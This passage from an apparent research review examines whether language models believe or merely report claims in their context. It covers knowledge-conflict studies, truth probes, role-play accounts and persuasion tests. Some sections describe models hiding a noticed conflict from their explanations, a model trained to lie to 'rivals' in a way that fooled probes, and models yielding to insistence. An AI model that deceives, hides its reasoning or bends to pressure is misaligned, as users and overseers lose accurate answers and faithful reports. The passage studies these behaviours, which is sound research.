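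Without any document, the five models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the model had no accurate belief to give up, and following a source was sensible. In a version of the test that told Llama what it had said earlier, it switched on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference between right and wrong answers.

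### Plausible documents and changing facts

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, dealt with that complication by using only questions that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The questions came from advanced tests in psychology, economics and health. For each question, they generated documents supporting a wrong answer, in formats ranging from social media posts to scientific articles. They recorded the model's answer and whether its response mentioned that the document contradicted the model's prior knowledge.

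On multiple-choice questions, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. They kept their original answers most often on an older set of problems whose claims plainly contradicted common sense. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the original answer. In more realistic tasks, the models detected nearly every implausible document but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. People also catch absurd claims more easily than subtle ones, so this pattern isn't unique to the models.

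Cases where a model adopted the wrong answer without telling the user about the conflict are harder to interpret. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often noted the conflict in their private reasoning but left it out of their explanations. A model that does this has detected the contradiction, but it may have answered according to the document without believing it, or it may have weighed the document against its prior knowledge and been persuaded.

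Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic jobs based on the documents, with either low stakes, such as updating personal notes, or high stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to do the job when the stakes were high. Claude tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 usually did the job and corrected the claim. But models flagged the conflict at similar rates at both levels. On Bratman's account, stakes should change what someone accepts for a purpose but not what they believe, and these two models' behaviour fits that quite well. The other three models made little or no distinction between low and high stakes.

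*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments in which context moved models more on facts that never change than on facts that change often. A reasonable reader would do the opposite, since a report that a country has a new prime minister should be easier to believe than a report that a dead author wrote a different book. How often a fact changes also mattered more than how popular it was.

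The measure might be partly responsible. It tracks how far the model's probabilities shift, and a model that already divides its probability among several prime ministers has less room to shift. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, a rough sign of how often the facts change, made no difference to his results. But his questions were mostly about films and books, whose facts hardly ever change, so he couldn't really test whether the frequency of change matters.

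Augenstein also warns that artificial conflicts exaggerate how often models reject their context. When her group used real documents, direct conflicts were rare. Models made more use of fact-checking articles, probably because these are assertive and direct. References to outside sources made little difference, although a careful reader would give them more weight.

### How the claim is worded

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of each false claim. They contradicted about 3,460 facts in 19 kinds of wording, nearly 66,000 statements in all, and tested 18 models with up to about 30 billion parameters. For example, after stating that London is the capital of France, they asked whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. A model counted as following the context only if it answered no to the first question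 and yes to the second. They excluded facts that the model got wrong without the statement.

Two versions of the paper give somewhat different rankings. In both, models follow commands, appeals to authority and emotional appeals more than average, and tentative claims less. The table adapts some of the wordings to Spain.

| Wording | Example | Context-following |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "According to the World Factbook, Spain's capital is Barcelona." | Higher |
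| Command | "Remember that Barcelona is Spain's capital." | Higher |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept that Barcelona is the damned capital!" | Higher |
| Low certainty | "Spain's capital might be Barcelona." | Lower |
| Supposition | "Suppose Barcelona is Spain's capital." | Higher in the revised version |
| Someone's belief | "My brother believes Spain's capital is Barcelona." | Lower in the revised version |
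| Counterfactual | "If Rome weren't Italy's capital, Barcelona would be Spain's." | Lower in the revised version |
| Presupposition | "Did the king cheer because Barcelona is Spain's capital?" | No clear difference |

Much of this is what a competent reader would do. An almanac is better evidence than a claim hedged with "might", and a brother's belief isn't the speaker's own claim. A question that follows a supposition should be answered as if the supposition were true, and telling someone to remember something can also mean telling them to take it for granted. The emotional appeals are the exception, since swearing at a model gives it no evidence about France. In the revised version of their paper, Du and colleagues also found that models followed claims addressed to a child more than average, perhaps because adults who talk to children this way in ordinary text are usually telling them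 something true.

These comparisons use ranks averaged across models, so they show which wordings tend to work better but not by how much. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less than smaller ones. In most cases, models also followed the claims less after further training as assistants, but a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters followed them more.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, studied the reverse mistake, in which a model relies on its knowledge when only the context matters. A typical prompt read "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and offered yes, no or undeterminable as answers. The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, using 18 expressions in place of "I believe".

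The models answered correctly less often when X was false, but the size of the gap depended on the expression. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 28 percentage points for "believe" and about 50 for "vaguely remember" and "am certain". For "seriously doubt" it reversed, and models did 14 points better when X was false. A model that checks the facts would produce that reversal, because it would answer yes on the wrong grounds that doubting a falsehood is correct.

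The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a sample of 9,000 responses, about 43% checked whether X was true. When X was false, those responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim tested whether the checking caused the errors by adding an instruction. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", telling the models that fact-checking wasn't their job raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. So the models could keep track of what the user believed, but often answered whether X was true instead.

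They also tried reducing the attention from the answer to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% and hardly affected how well the model classified claims as true or false. It barely helped the other nine models.

These mistakes count against the idea that a model simply repeats its context. The context contained the answer word for word, but the models answered from what they had learned about the world instead. This tendency varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93% of false beliefs expressed with "believe", while one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters confirmed only 33%.

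### Effects that no reader would defend

Fouilhé and colleagues provide the best evidence against the view that models treat context as a reasonable reader would. They gave 31 models text such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and varied details that should not affect the answer. In one test they inserted about 100 words on plant cell biology between the false statement and the question. For Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families the same passage often lowered the share, by 38.8 percentage points in one Ministral model.

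The form of the question mattered even more. With the question-and-answer format above, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it had learned, but it did so 95% of the time when the text instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model follow it in 85 to 97% of cases. The smallest Pythia model was about as likely to answer "London" after reading that the capital is *not* London as after reading that it is, which suggests it was copying a nearby city name regardless of the sentence's meaning. Larger Pythia models were much better at taking the "not" into account.

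Larger models tended to give the learned answer more often, and 17 of the 31 models gave it more often when the question was about a widely written-about country. A country's fame made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, perhaps because that model had seen enough text to learn even the obscure capitals well. Further training raised reliance on learned answers by 21 points on average in one version of Ministral but lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

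Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context isn't a stable property of a model. Their set-up probably makes it look less stable than it is in ordinary use. They gave every model raw text, without the formatting that marks a user's message, and limited each answer to about ten tokens. In raw text, "Of course, the capital of Poland is" may signal that common knowledge comes next, much as "A:" after a passage signals a reading exercise. Still, it is hard to imagine a cue about plant cells, and a model that believes Warsaw is the capital of Poland should answer "Warsaw" however the sentence begins.

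### Heads that favour memory or context

A model might switch so easily between learned facts and the context because different parts of it supply the two answers. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin and colleagues identified some attention heads that mainly bring in learned facts and others that mainly bring in information from the context. Disabling heads of one kind shifted the model's answers towards the other source. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had also found heads that promoted one answer or the other, in experiments that Fouilhé and colleagues repeated.

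The heads' roles aren't fixed, though. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li, Chen and Tong found in 2025 that a "memory head" can become a "context head", and the reverse, when the conflict between passage and memory changes only slightly. The effect of changing several heads together also isn't the sum of their separate effects. So no single mechanism controls how much a model relies on its context.

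If learned facts and context reach the output by partly separate routes, the old answer can stay available even when the model gives the new one, which would explain why GPT-5.5 could go back to it on request. But a system with no beliefs at all could also have one component that recalls and another that copies. The attention heads show where an answer came from, but not whether the model believes it, since a person can get a fact from a page either by learning it or by just reading it aloud.

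### A control that would separate reporting from believing

Most of these designs don't separate believing a passage from answering according to it. Longpre and colleagues trained their models to answer from a passage, and half of Jeripity Venkata's instructions told the model to do so. In other cases the researchers put a claim before a question without saying how the model should use it. Models learn from school exercises, search tools and reading tests that a question after a passage is about the passage. A model that answers "Barcelona" may therefore only be reporting what the text says, or taking it as a premise.

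Telling a model to use its own knowledge doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who has just learned that Spain moved its capital could reasonably take the instruction to mean "answer as you would have before you read this", and say Madrid. Jeripity Venkata also warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it not to use the document, which gave a persuaded model a new reason to doubt what it had read. His two instructions cover what the document says and what the model already knew, but a test of belief needs a third question, about what is true now.

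A better experiment would give separate copies of a model the same passage about Barcelona and ask each copy a different question. One would ask what the passage says, another what the model would have answered without it, and a third where the capital really is, all things considered. The passage would come from an official gazette in half the trials and an anonymous comment in the other half. Three kinds of model would then give different answers:

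| | What does the passage say? | What would you have said before? | Where is it really? (anonymous comment) | Where is it really? (official gazette) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reports the passage | Barcelona | Madrid | Madrid | Madrid |
| Revises on good evidence | Barcelona | Madrid | Madrid | Barcelona |
| Follows whatever text is nearby | Barcelona | Barcelona | Barcelona | Barcelona |

The model would have to get the facts right every time without a passage, and the facts would have to be ones that could really have changed. The researchers should also repeat the third question with irrelevant filler, with the passage in a different place, and with a different opening to the sentence. If those changes moved the answer as much as the gazette did, the second row would no longer describe the model, even if the model's average scores matched that row.

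A model could still humour the person who supplied the passage, so the third question is best asked indirectly. The researchers could ask the model to address a real letter to the Spanish parliament, without mentioning capitals, and check which city it writes.

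## What changes inside a model when it adopts a premise

If a model answers "Barcelona" only because it is supposing a premise, its activations should still represent Madrid as the real capital of Spain. They should not do so if the model has changed its mind or never had a belief about the capital.

Retaining information about an old claim doesn't show that a model still believes it. Someone who has changed her mind about Spain's capital can remember that she used to say Madrid. Similarly, a model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so it can always recall the link between Spain and Madrid. To tell whether the model still believes the old claim, we have to check whether its activations during the conversation represent that claim as true.

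### Whose view of the premise counts

Suppose a prompt states that "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect, and then presents the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December. A model that accepts the denial should become less confident in the hypothesis, while a model that relies on its own judgment of the premise should ignore the denial. The mention of winter may even make the second model more confident, because the premise supports the hypothesis.

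Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used truth probes to see which of these happens. They recorded the probability a probe gave a hypothesis on its own, p(h), after a premise the prompt called correct, p(h; q⁺), and after the same premise when the prompt called it incorrect, p(h; q⁻). The *premise effect* is the change that the affirmed premise makes:

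PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Two error scores then measure the effect of the denied premise as a multiple of PE:

E3 = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, or 0 if this is negative

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E3 is high when denying the premise pushes the probe in the same direction as affirming it, which is a mistake if the model is accepting what the prompt states. E4 is high when affirming and denying the premise lead to different verdicts, which is a mistake if the model is relying on its own view.

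Suppose the hypothesis gets 0.6 on its own and 0.9 after the affirmed premise, so the premise effect is 0.3.

| Probability after the denied premise | E3 | E4 | What the verdict follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.3 = 1.67 | The prompt |
| 0.88 | 0.28 / 0.3 = 0.93 | 0.02 / 0.3 = 0.07 | The model's own view of the premise |

The two scores always add up to at least 1, so no probe can do well on both. A perfectly coherent reasoner who trusted only her own view would show no premise effect, because she would already have taken the New York winter into account. A rise from 0.6 to 0.88 would mean the model had not been fully using the information it already had.

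On school science questions, the verdicts mostly followed the prompt. One logistic-regression probe was trained on hypotheses without premises, in the most accurate layer of Llama 2 7B. For hypotheses that followed from their premises, its average score was 0.50 when the hypothesis appeared alone, 0.78 when the premises were affirmed first, and 0.59 when they were denied first. The probe's E3 was 0.21 and its E4 was 1.36.

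Verdicts on descriptions of pictures followed the prompt less closely. After the prompt denied a description such as "Four children are playing in some water", claims like "The children are wet" still became more probable. For a probe trained with premises present, E3 was 0.63 and E4 was 0.42. The models couldn't see the pictures, so this result can't have come from their own beliefs about what the pictures showed. The shared subject matter probably affected the verdicts more than the word "incorrect" did.

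If a model kept its prior beliefs separate from what the prompt said, there might be a layer where a probe could classify hypotheses accurately regardless of the premises. Schouten and colleagues found no such layer in Llama 2 7B, and infer that models don't represent their prior beliefs fully independently of the context. They leave open that prior and contextual beliefs might have separate directions within the same layer. In OLMo 7B, training to follow instructions made the later layers depend more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise.

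They also moved a premise's activations towards falsehood in Llama 2 13B. This lowered the probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise, by at most about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of those that contradicted it. So the model seems to use how it has marked the premise when it evaluates the hypothesis.

But irrelevant text also changed the probes' verdicts. Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters in some premises with random ones, producing sentences such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." For many probes trained without premises, this gibberish changed the verdict about as much as the real premise did. For probes trained with premises, it still had roughly half the effect of a real premise. The researchers conclude that attributing beliefs to models based on current truth probes is "unfaithful" to what the models are doing. The models tested date from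 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Newer models may be more coherent.

### Following a truth direction through a conversation

Premises labelled "correct" and "incorrect" are an unusual kind of context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B with longer and more natural conversations. They wrote yes-or-no questions, added either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the model's activations on that reply. A probe trained on basic facts then scored both answers from these activations. They subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right one's to get a *margin*, which is negative when the probe scores the wrong answer as more factual.

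In a first test, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the conversation then included two reversed answers, such as that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The margin became negative even for science questions that had not come up in the conversation. This could mean that the probe had been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

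To separate the two, the researchers trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the same questions, looking for a direction that distinguished true from false answers even when the model was meant to give false ones. They found one, which supports the supposition view for this simple game, because Gemma's activations still separated true answers from false ones on opposite day even though it answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly.

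They then replayed two conversations produced by other models, as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and eventually called itself a god. The table shows the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
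|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The improved probe showed the same pattern in nearly all the layers where it worked. The margin for general facts stayed positive, and the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The chakra result is easier to interpret, because scoring the other conversation assumes that a language model isn't conscious, which some people dispute.

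Gemma's answers and activations changed together, and only on the subject under discussion, as one would expect if its beliefs about chakras had changed. On opposite day, by contrast, it had switched to giving false answers in general.

The margin flipped in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the effect didn't depend on using another model's words. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker changes, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change on these subjects.

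### Stories, arguments and roles

If Gemma had only supposed what these conversations said, it should have kept marking the real answers as true, but judging by this probe, it didn't. When the pretence was explicit, the margin moved much less than it did after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues had a user ask for a science-fiction story, gave the model a story as its reply, and then asked factual questions. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun. It moved more after a story about a language model that became conscious and had the same name as the model they were testing.

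This matters to the supposition view because a story contains as many false claims as a conversation about chakras does. If false text were enough to flip the truth marker, the sun story should have flipped it too. The supposition view predicts that it wouldn't, since readers of such a story don't come to believe in solar civilisations. The view explains the conversations less well, because nothing indicated to the model that it was pretending.

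The questions also related differently to the text before them. Once a story is over, a question about the sun is naturally about the real sun, but a question at the end of a long conversation about chakras is the next turn of that conversation, so the expected answer is the one the speaker has been giving. The researchers could test how much this explains by asking what is true *within* the story and checking whether the margin then flips.

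They prefer to explain the flips as role-play. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, whereas a person's beliefs don't usually reverse every time somebody else speaks. Murray Shanahan, who proposed the role-play account with two colleagues, also co-wrote this study.

The chakra conversation provided further support for role-play. The researchers added one exchange in which the user told the model it had been under evaluation and asked it to review its answers, and the model criticised what it had said. The margin then moved substantially back towards the right answers but did not become positive again. The similarity between live and replayed conversations also fits role-play, since a conversation can give the model a role regardless of who wrote it.

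The role-play account is consistent with a truth marker that changes with the character, because it doesn't assume a believer behind the role. The supposition account does, so the marker's swings in the argument count against that account if the probe was measuring the model's beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues found much less change when they prompted Llama to play historical figures. Llama reliably took on the role, identifying itself correctly in every test, but its representation of truth changed little. The role still had some effect inside the model, because for all 15 characters, false claims the character would have accepted scored higher relative to false claims he would have rejected.

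The conflict between the two studies may be smaller than it looks. The Darwin prompt openly assigned the model a role, and the tests mostly concerned claims that hadn't come up in the conversation. Gemma processed many turns, attributed to it, that had already endorsed the claims being tested. Explicit framing might keep the truth marker stable, or repeated endorsement might shift it, but neither study varied the two separately.

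### Which answer dominates the reasoning

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, did without a truth probe and asked how strongly each of two competing answers is present while a model reasons. Their measure, *belief dominance*, works as follows:

1. The model gets a question with a false claim. For example, the researchers might write that the BBC gives New York as France's capital, and then ask what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer.
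2. The researchers take the activations at each step of that reasoning, from a range of middle and upper layers.
3. They insert each one into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue the sentence.
4. If the continuation mentions Paris, that counts towards Paris, and likewise for New York. An answer's dominance is the share of activations from which the model produces it.
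5. They subtract the false answer's dominance from the original answer's. A positive result means that Paris was more prominent during the reasoning.

They used only facts that the model knew. The table gives the median difference for 300 questions.

| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
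| A neutral mention of the false answer ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

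Merely mentioning New York had a fairly small effect, so the measure doesn't just reflect which words are in the prompt. An encyclopedia shifted the balance more than a Reddit post did, by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama, as it should if the measure tracks belief.

The instructions made a bigger difference, about 0.48 in Gemma and 0.14 in Llama. A measure of belief should respond more to an encyclopedia entry, which is evidence about France, than to an instruction to treat the user as authoritative, which is not. This measure seems closer to what Bratman and Soter call acceptance, since it depends heavily on which premise the model has been told to work from.

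The measure matches the model's final answer. The difference was generally positive when a model kept its original answer, and it was negative when the model switched. In both models, the difference was also further from zero after a switch, which may mean that the false answer has to become especially prominent before the model gives it.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether dominance influences the answer by amplifying the answer the model had not chosen. They did this by adding an activation that represented that answer to later steps of the reasoning. On factual questions, this shifted the final probabilities toward the amplified answer in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Any shift in that direction counted as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

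They define a belief as a representation that guides what the model does next, whether or not the model marks it as true. On this measure, a defence lawyer's closing speech would score highly for "innocent" whatever the lawyer believed. A detective's reasoning would also score highly for "guilty" while she was ruling a suspect out, although averaging over a stretch of reasoning reduces the effect of passing mentions. The experiment shows that context changes which answer guides a model's reasoning, but not whether the model still marks the other answer as true.

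### Three readings of a flipped truth direction

When a probe that used to mark "Madrid" as true starts to mark "Barcelona" as true instead, there are at least three possible explanations.

**The belief has changed.** The model now takes Barcelona to be the capital, at least for the length of the conversation. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) favours a similar explanation of a case in which medical evidence names a toaster as the treatment. A probe trained to separate medical from non-medical terms began to classify "toaster" as a medical intervention after about six mentions. The paper describes this as a rapid loss of the model's original knowledge.

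The weights still hold everything the model knew about toasters, so "loss" is too strong a word. The probe also tracked what kind of thing the word stood for in the text. Anyone reading about a trial of "toaster" would soon think of it as the name of a treatment, without forgetting what a toaster is.

**The direction represents what the model treats as true in the current conversation**, which is usually also what it takes to be true in reality. This explains why the margin could partly recover after one exchange that included no new facts about chakras. It also fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a probe classified claims implanted by a prompt as true until the researchers told the model to scrutinise its beliefs.

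When two copies of the model argued, the margin depended on which copy was talking, even though both were in the same conversation. If the direction marked common ground in Stalnaker's sense (what the speakers jointly accept), the margin should have held steady, because the copies never agreed. "True according to the current speaker" describes the direction better, and is close to what the role-play account predicts.

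**The probe is applied to a kind of text it wasn't trained on.** The direction it uses to detect truth may represent something else there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. Jayabahu used a game in which a prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. He rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, and trained it until it lied to every rival.

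He trained one probe only on conversations with allies. He scored it by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen case where the value was 1 above one where it was 0, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. On conversations with rivals, the probe scored 0.006. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same final-layer activations, so the first probe's score alone doesn't show that the model had come to represent the false value as true.

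The first probe failed because, with allies, the true value and the model's expected answer were always the same, so its training data couldn't determine which of the two it should read. With rivals, they were always opposite, so a probe that had learned to read the expected answer got the truth backwards. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of its advantage.

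Lampinen and colleagues guarded against this mistake by including opposite day in the training data, but their probe may still fail in other kinds of conversation. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on both allies and rivals to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the secret value, the probe's score fell as low as 0.282. Probes trained on the new version reached 1.000 in the later layers. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, directions found by contrast-consistent search often misclassified even general facts after a long conversation.

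The direction may also turn as context accumulates. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) took four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and compared the direction from false to true with and without a passage in the context. The two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and came closer together in the middle ones, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the direction further than passages that agreed. In three of the models, the angle grew again in the later layers after contradicting passages.

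Adarsh and colleagues told the model to either support or refute each statement, and used the known facts to label which side was true. So for any single statement, the true and false sides also differ in whether they support or refute it. The passage may have changed how the model represents agreeing with someone, as well as how it represents truth. Either way, a probe trained on isolated sentences will be least reliable in the contradicting contexts where researchers most want to use it.

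For the chakra conversation, "true according to the current speaker" seems the best of these explanations, because it accounts for the swings in the argument, the partial recovery and the small effect of stories. But during the recovery, the margin for general facts unexpectedly fell, while Gemma still answered about 95% of those questions correctly. This suggests that the probe became less reliable as the conversation went on.

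### An experiment to separate them

The three readings predict different things about how a flipped probe will behave next. Suppose a model has come, over a long conversation, to say that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and a probe now marks that claim as true. Researchers could make copies of the conversation at that point and continue each one differently:

| | Probe's verdict on "The embassies are in Barcelona", which nobody has mentioned | Verdict on "Barcelona is the capital" when the user asks for reversed answers | Verdict on "Barcelona is the capital" when the user sets the conversation aside and asks for help with a real letter |
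|---|---|---|---|
| The belief has changed | True | True | True |
| "True in this conversation" | True | True | False |
| Probe outside its range | Unpredictable | May flip | Unpredictable |

The user should set the conversation aside without giving evidence about Spain, because evidence could change a real belief too. Other copies should receive gibberish of the kind Schouten and colleagues used. If the gibberish changed the probe's verdict as much as the embassies or the letter did, the probe would be unreliable in this setting and the rest of the row would mean little.

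None of this would yet show whether the model still represents Madrid as the capital while it answers "Barcelona". To find out, the researchers need a second probe, trained on many kinds of conversation in which the truth, the speaker's claims and the expected answer differ from one another. They should test it on facts and kinds of conversation absent from its training data. If it still marked Madrid as the real capital while the first probe marked Barcelona, the model would be representing both what is true and what the conversation treats as true, as a person does when supposing something.

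Even if the second probe scored perfectly, it could be reading information that the model carries but doesn't use. In Jayabahu's game, the secret value could be recovered from one direction in the lying model's activations, but pushing the activations along that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths he tested. The prompt had stated the value, so the probe may have been reading a leftover copy of it. The researchers would therefore also have to push the surviving mark for Madrid towards falsehood while the model writes its letter to the Spanish parliament, and check whether the address changes.

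## Whether models yield to evidence or to pressure

A selective believer changes her mind more readily for good evidence than for insistence, and less readily the surer she was at first. Researchers can check whether a model's answers follow this pattern without examining its internals. Most experiments have tested only part of the pattern, such as how much persuasion changes a model's answers or whether the model is less likely to change answers it is confident in. A few recent experiments vary evidence and pressure separately.

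### What debate and reading change

Geng and colleagues questioned models before and after four activities. In debate, two assistants from different model families argued opposite sides of a question. In persuasion, one assistant spent ten rounds trying to win the other over with a single technique, such as giving information or appealing to empathy. In reading, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In research, the model itself looked for material on the subject and wrote a report.

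The researchers also set tasks in which a model's choice of tool or action implied a stance, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Another model judged which stance each choice implied. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, then the percentage of choices that changed. The persuasion figures are for attempts to persuade the model by giving it information.

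| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
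| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Models' answers and actions often changed by different amounts. Persuasion reversed GPT-5's answers much more often than its actions, while debate changed Claude's actions more than its answers. Answers mostly changed in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A belief should guide both, so these gaps are a reason not to count every changed answer as a changed belief. Even matching percentages wouldn't show that answers and actions changed together, because a model could change its answers on one set of questions and its actions on another.

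Large shifts in these experiments also don't show that the models gave in to pressure. The debates were about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, and Geng and colleagues chose subjects on which models tend to disagree. The reading and research tests used 51 political questions on issues such as gun control and abortion. Ten rounds of argument can be a good reason to reconsider a moral dilemma, and there is no answer key for checking which side should have given way. It would be much more worrying if GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers about capital cities.

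Comparing the techniques doesn't settle whether GPT-5 was responding to reasons either. Giving information reversed 72.7% of its answers, while appealing to values reversed 60.8%. But when the model rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values shifted its ratings more, by 35.6 points compared with 29.4 for information.

In one analysis, Geng and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a text changed a model's answers. They took a few conservative texts that changed 90% of Grok 4's answers and masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Grok still changed 90% of its answers. They infer that a text's general framing affects models' answers more than specific information does, which would count against the idea that models respond to evidence. However, Grok also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text was enough.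 The researchers also acknowledge that sentences that resemble a question aren't always the ones that bear on its answer.

### Persuasion on questions with known answers

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a post was hateful. They had GPT-4o write messages arguing for the wrong answer by repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and sent up to four of them to the model being tested. After each message, they asked the original question separately and read the answer from the model's output probabilities. This check would catch a model that rejected an argument in its reply but still changed its answer to the question.

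On general facts, GPT-4o mini resisted the plain messages 84.0% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 4.3%. Size didn't explain the differences between models, since a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters resisted more than the 72-billion-parameter version, averaged across all three subjects. Answers to medical questions were the easiest to overturn. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) similarly reports that, among nine frontier models, skill at diagnosis did not guarantee that a model would keep a correct diagnosis under escalating pressure.

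Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. They didn't filter by the confidence of each model they tested, so some of the answers that smaller models abandoned may have been ones they were unsure about from the start. The models' own confidence ratings support this, because lower initial confidence went with an earlier change of answer.

Asking for those ratings usually made the models easier to persuade, lowering average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Psychologists have found roughly the opposite in people, whose attitudes become harder to change when expressed repeatedly. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's stated confidence may be only weakly related to whatever keeps its answer stable.

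They then tried two remedies. One was an instruction to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments. The other was to train each model on 400 cases in which models had given in, teaching it to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model kept its answer.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
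| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

The differences between families are hard to explain, partly because GPT-4o mini was trained through OpenAI's service and the others with a method that adjusts few parameters. The near-perfect score is also ambiguous. Every message argued for a falsehood, so a model that had learned to ignore all arguments would have scored 100%. The test also needed messages that corrected a model's mistakes.

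### Whether confidence protects an answer

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* requires only that a model not defer more when it is more confident. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked questions about code, science, mathematics and obscure facts, challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the model kept it. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated how closely the ranking of the groups by confidence matched their ranking by how often the model kept its answer. A score of +1 means that the model kept its answers more often in every more confident group, and −1 means that it kept them less often.

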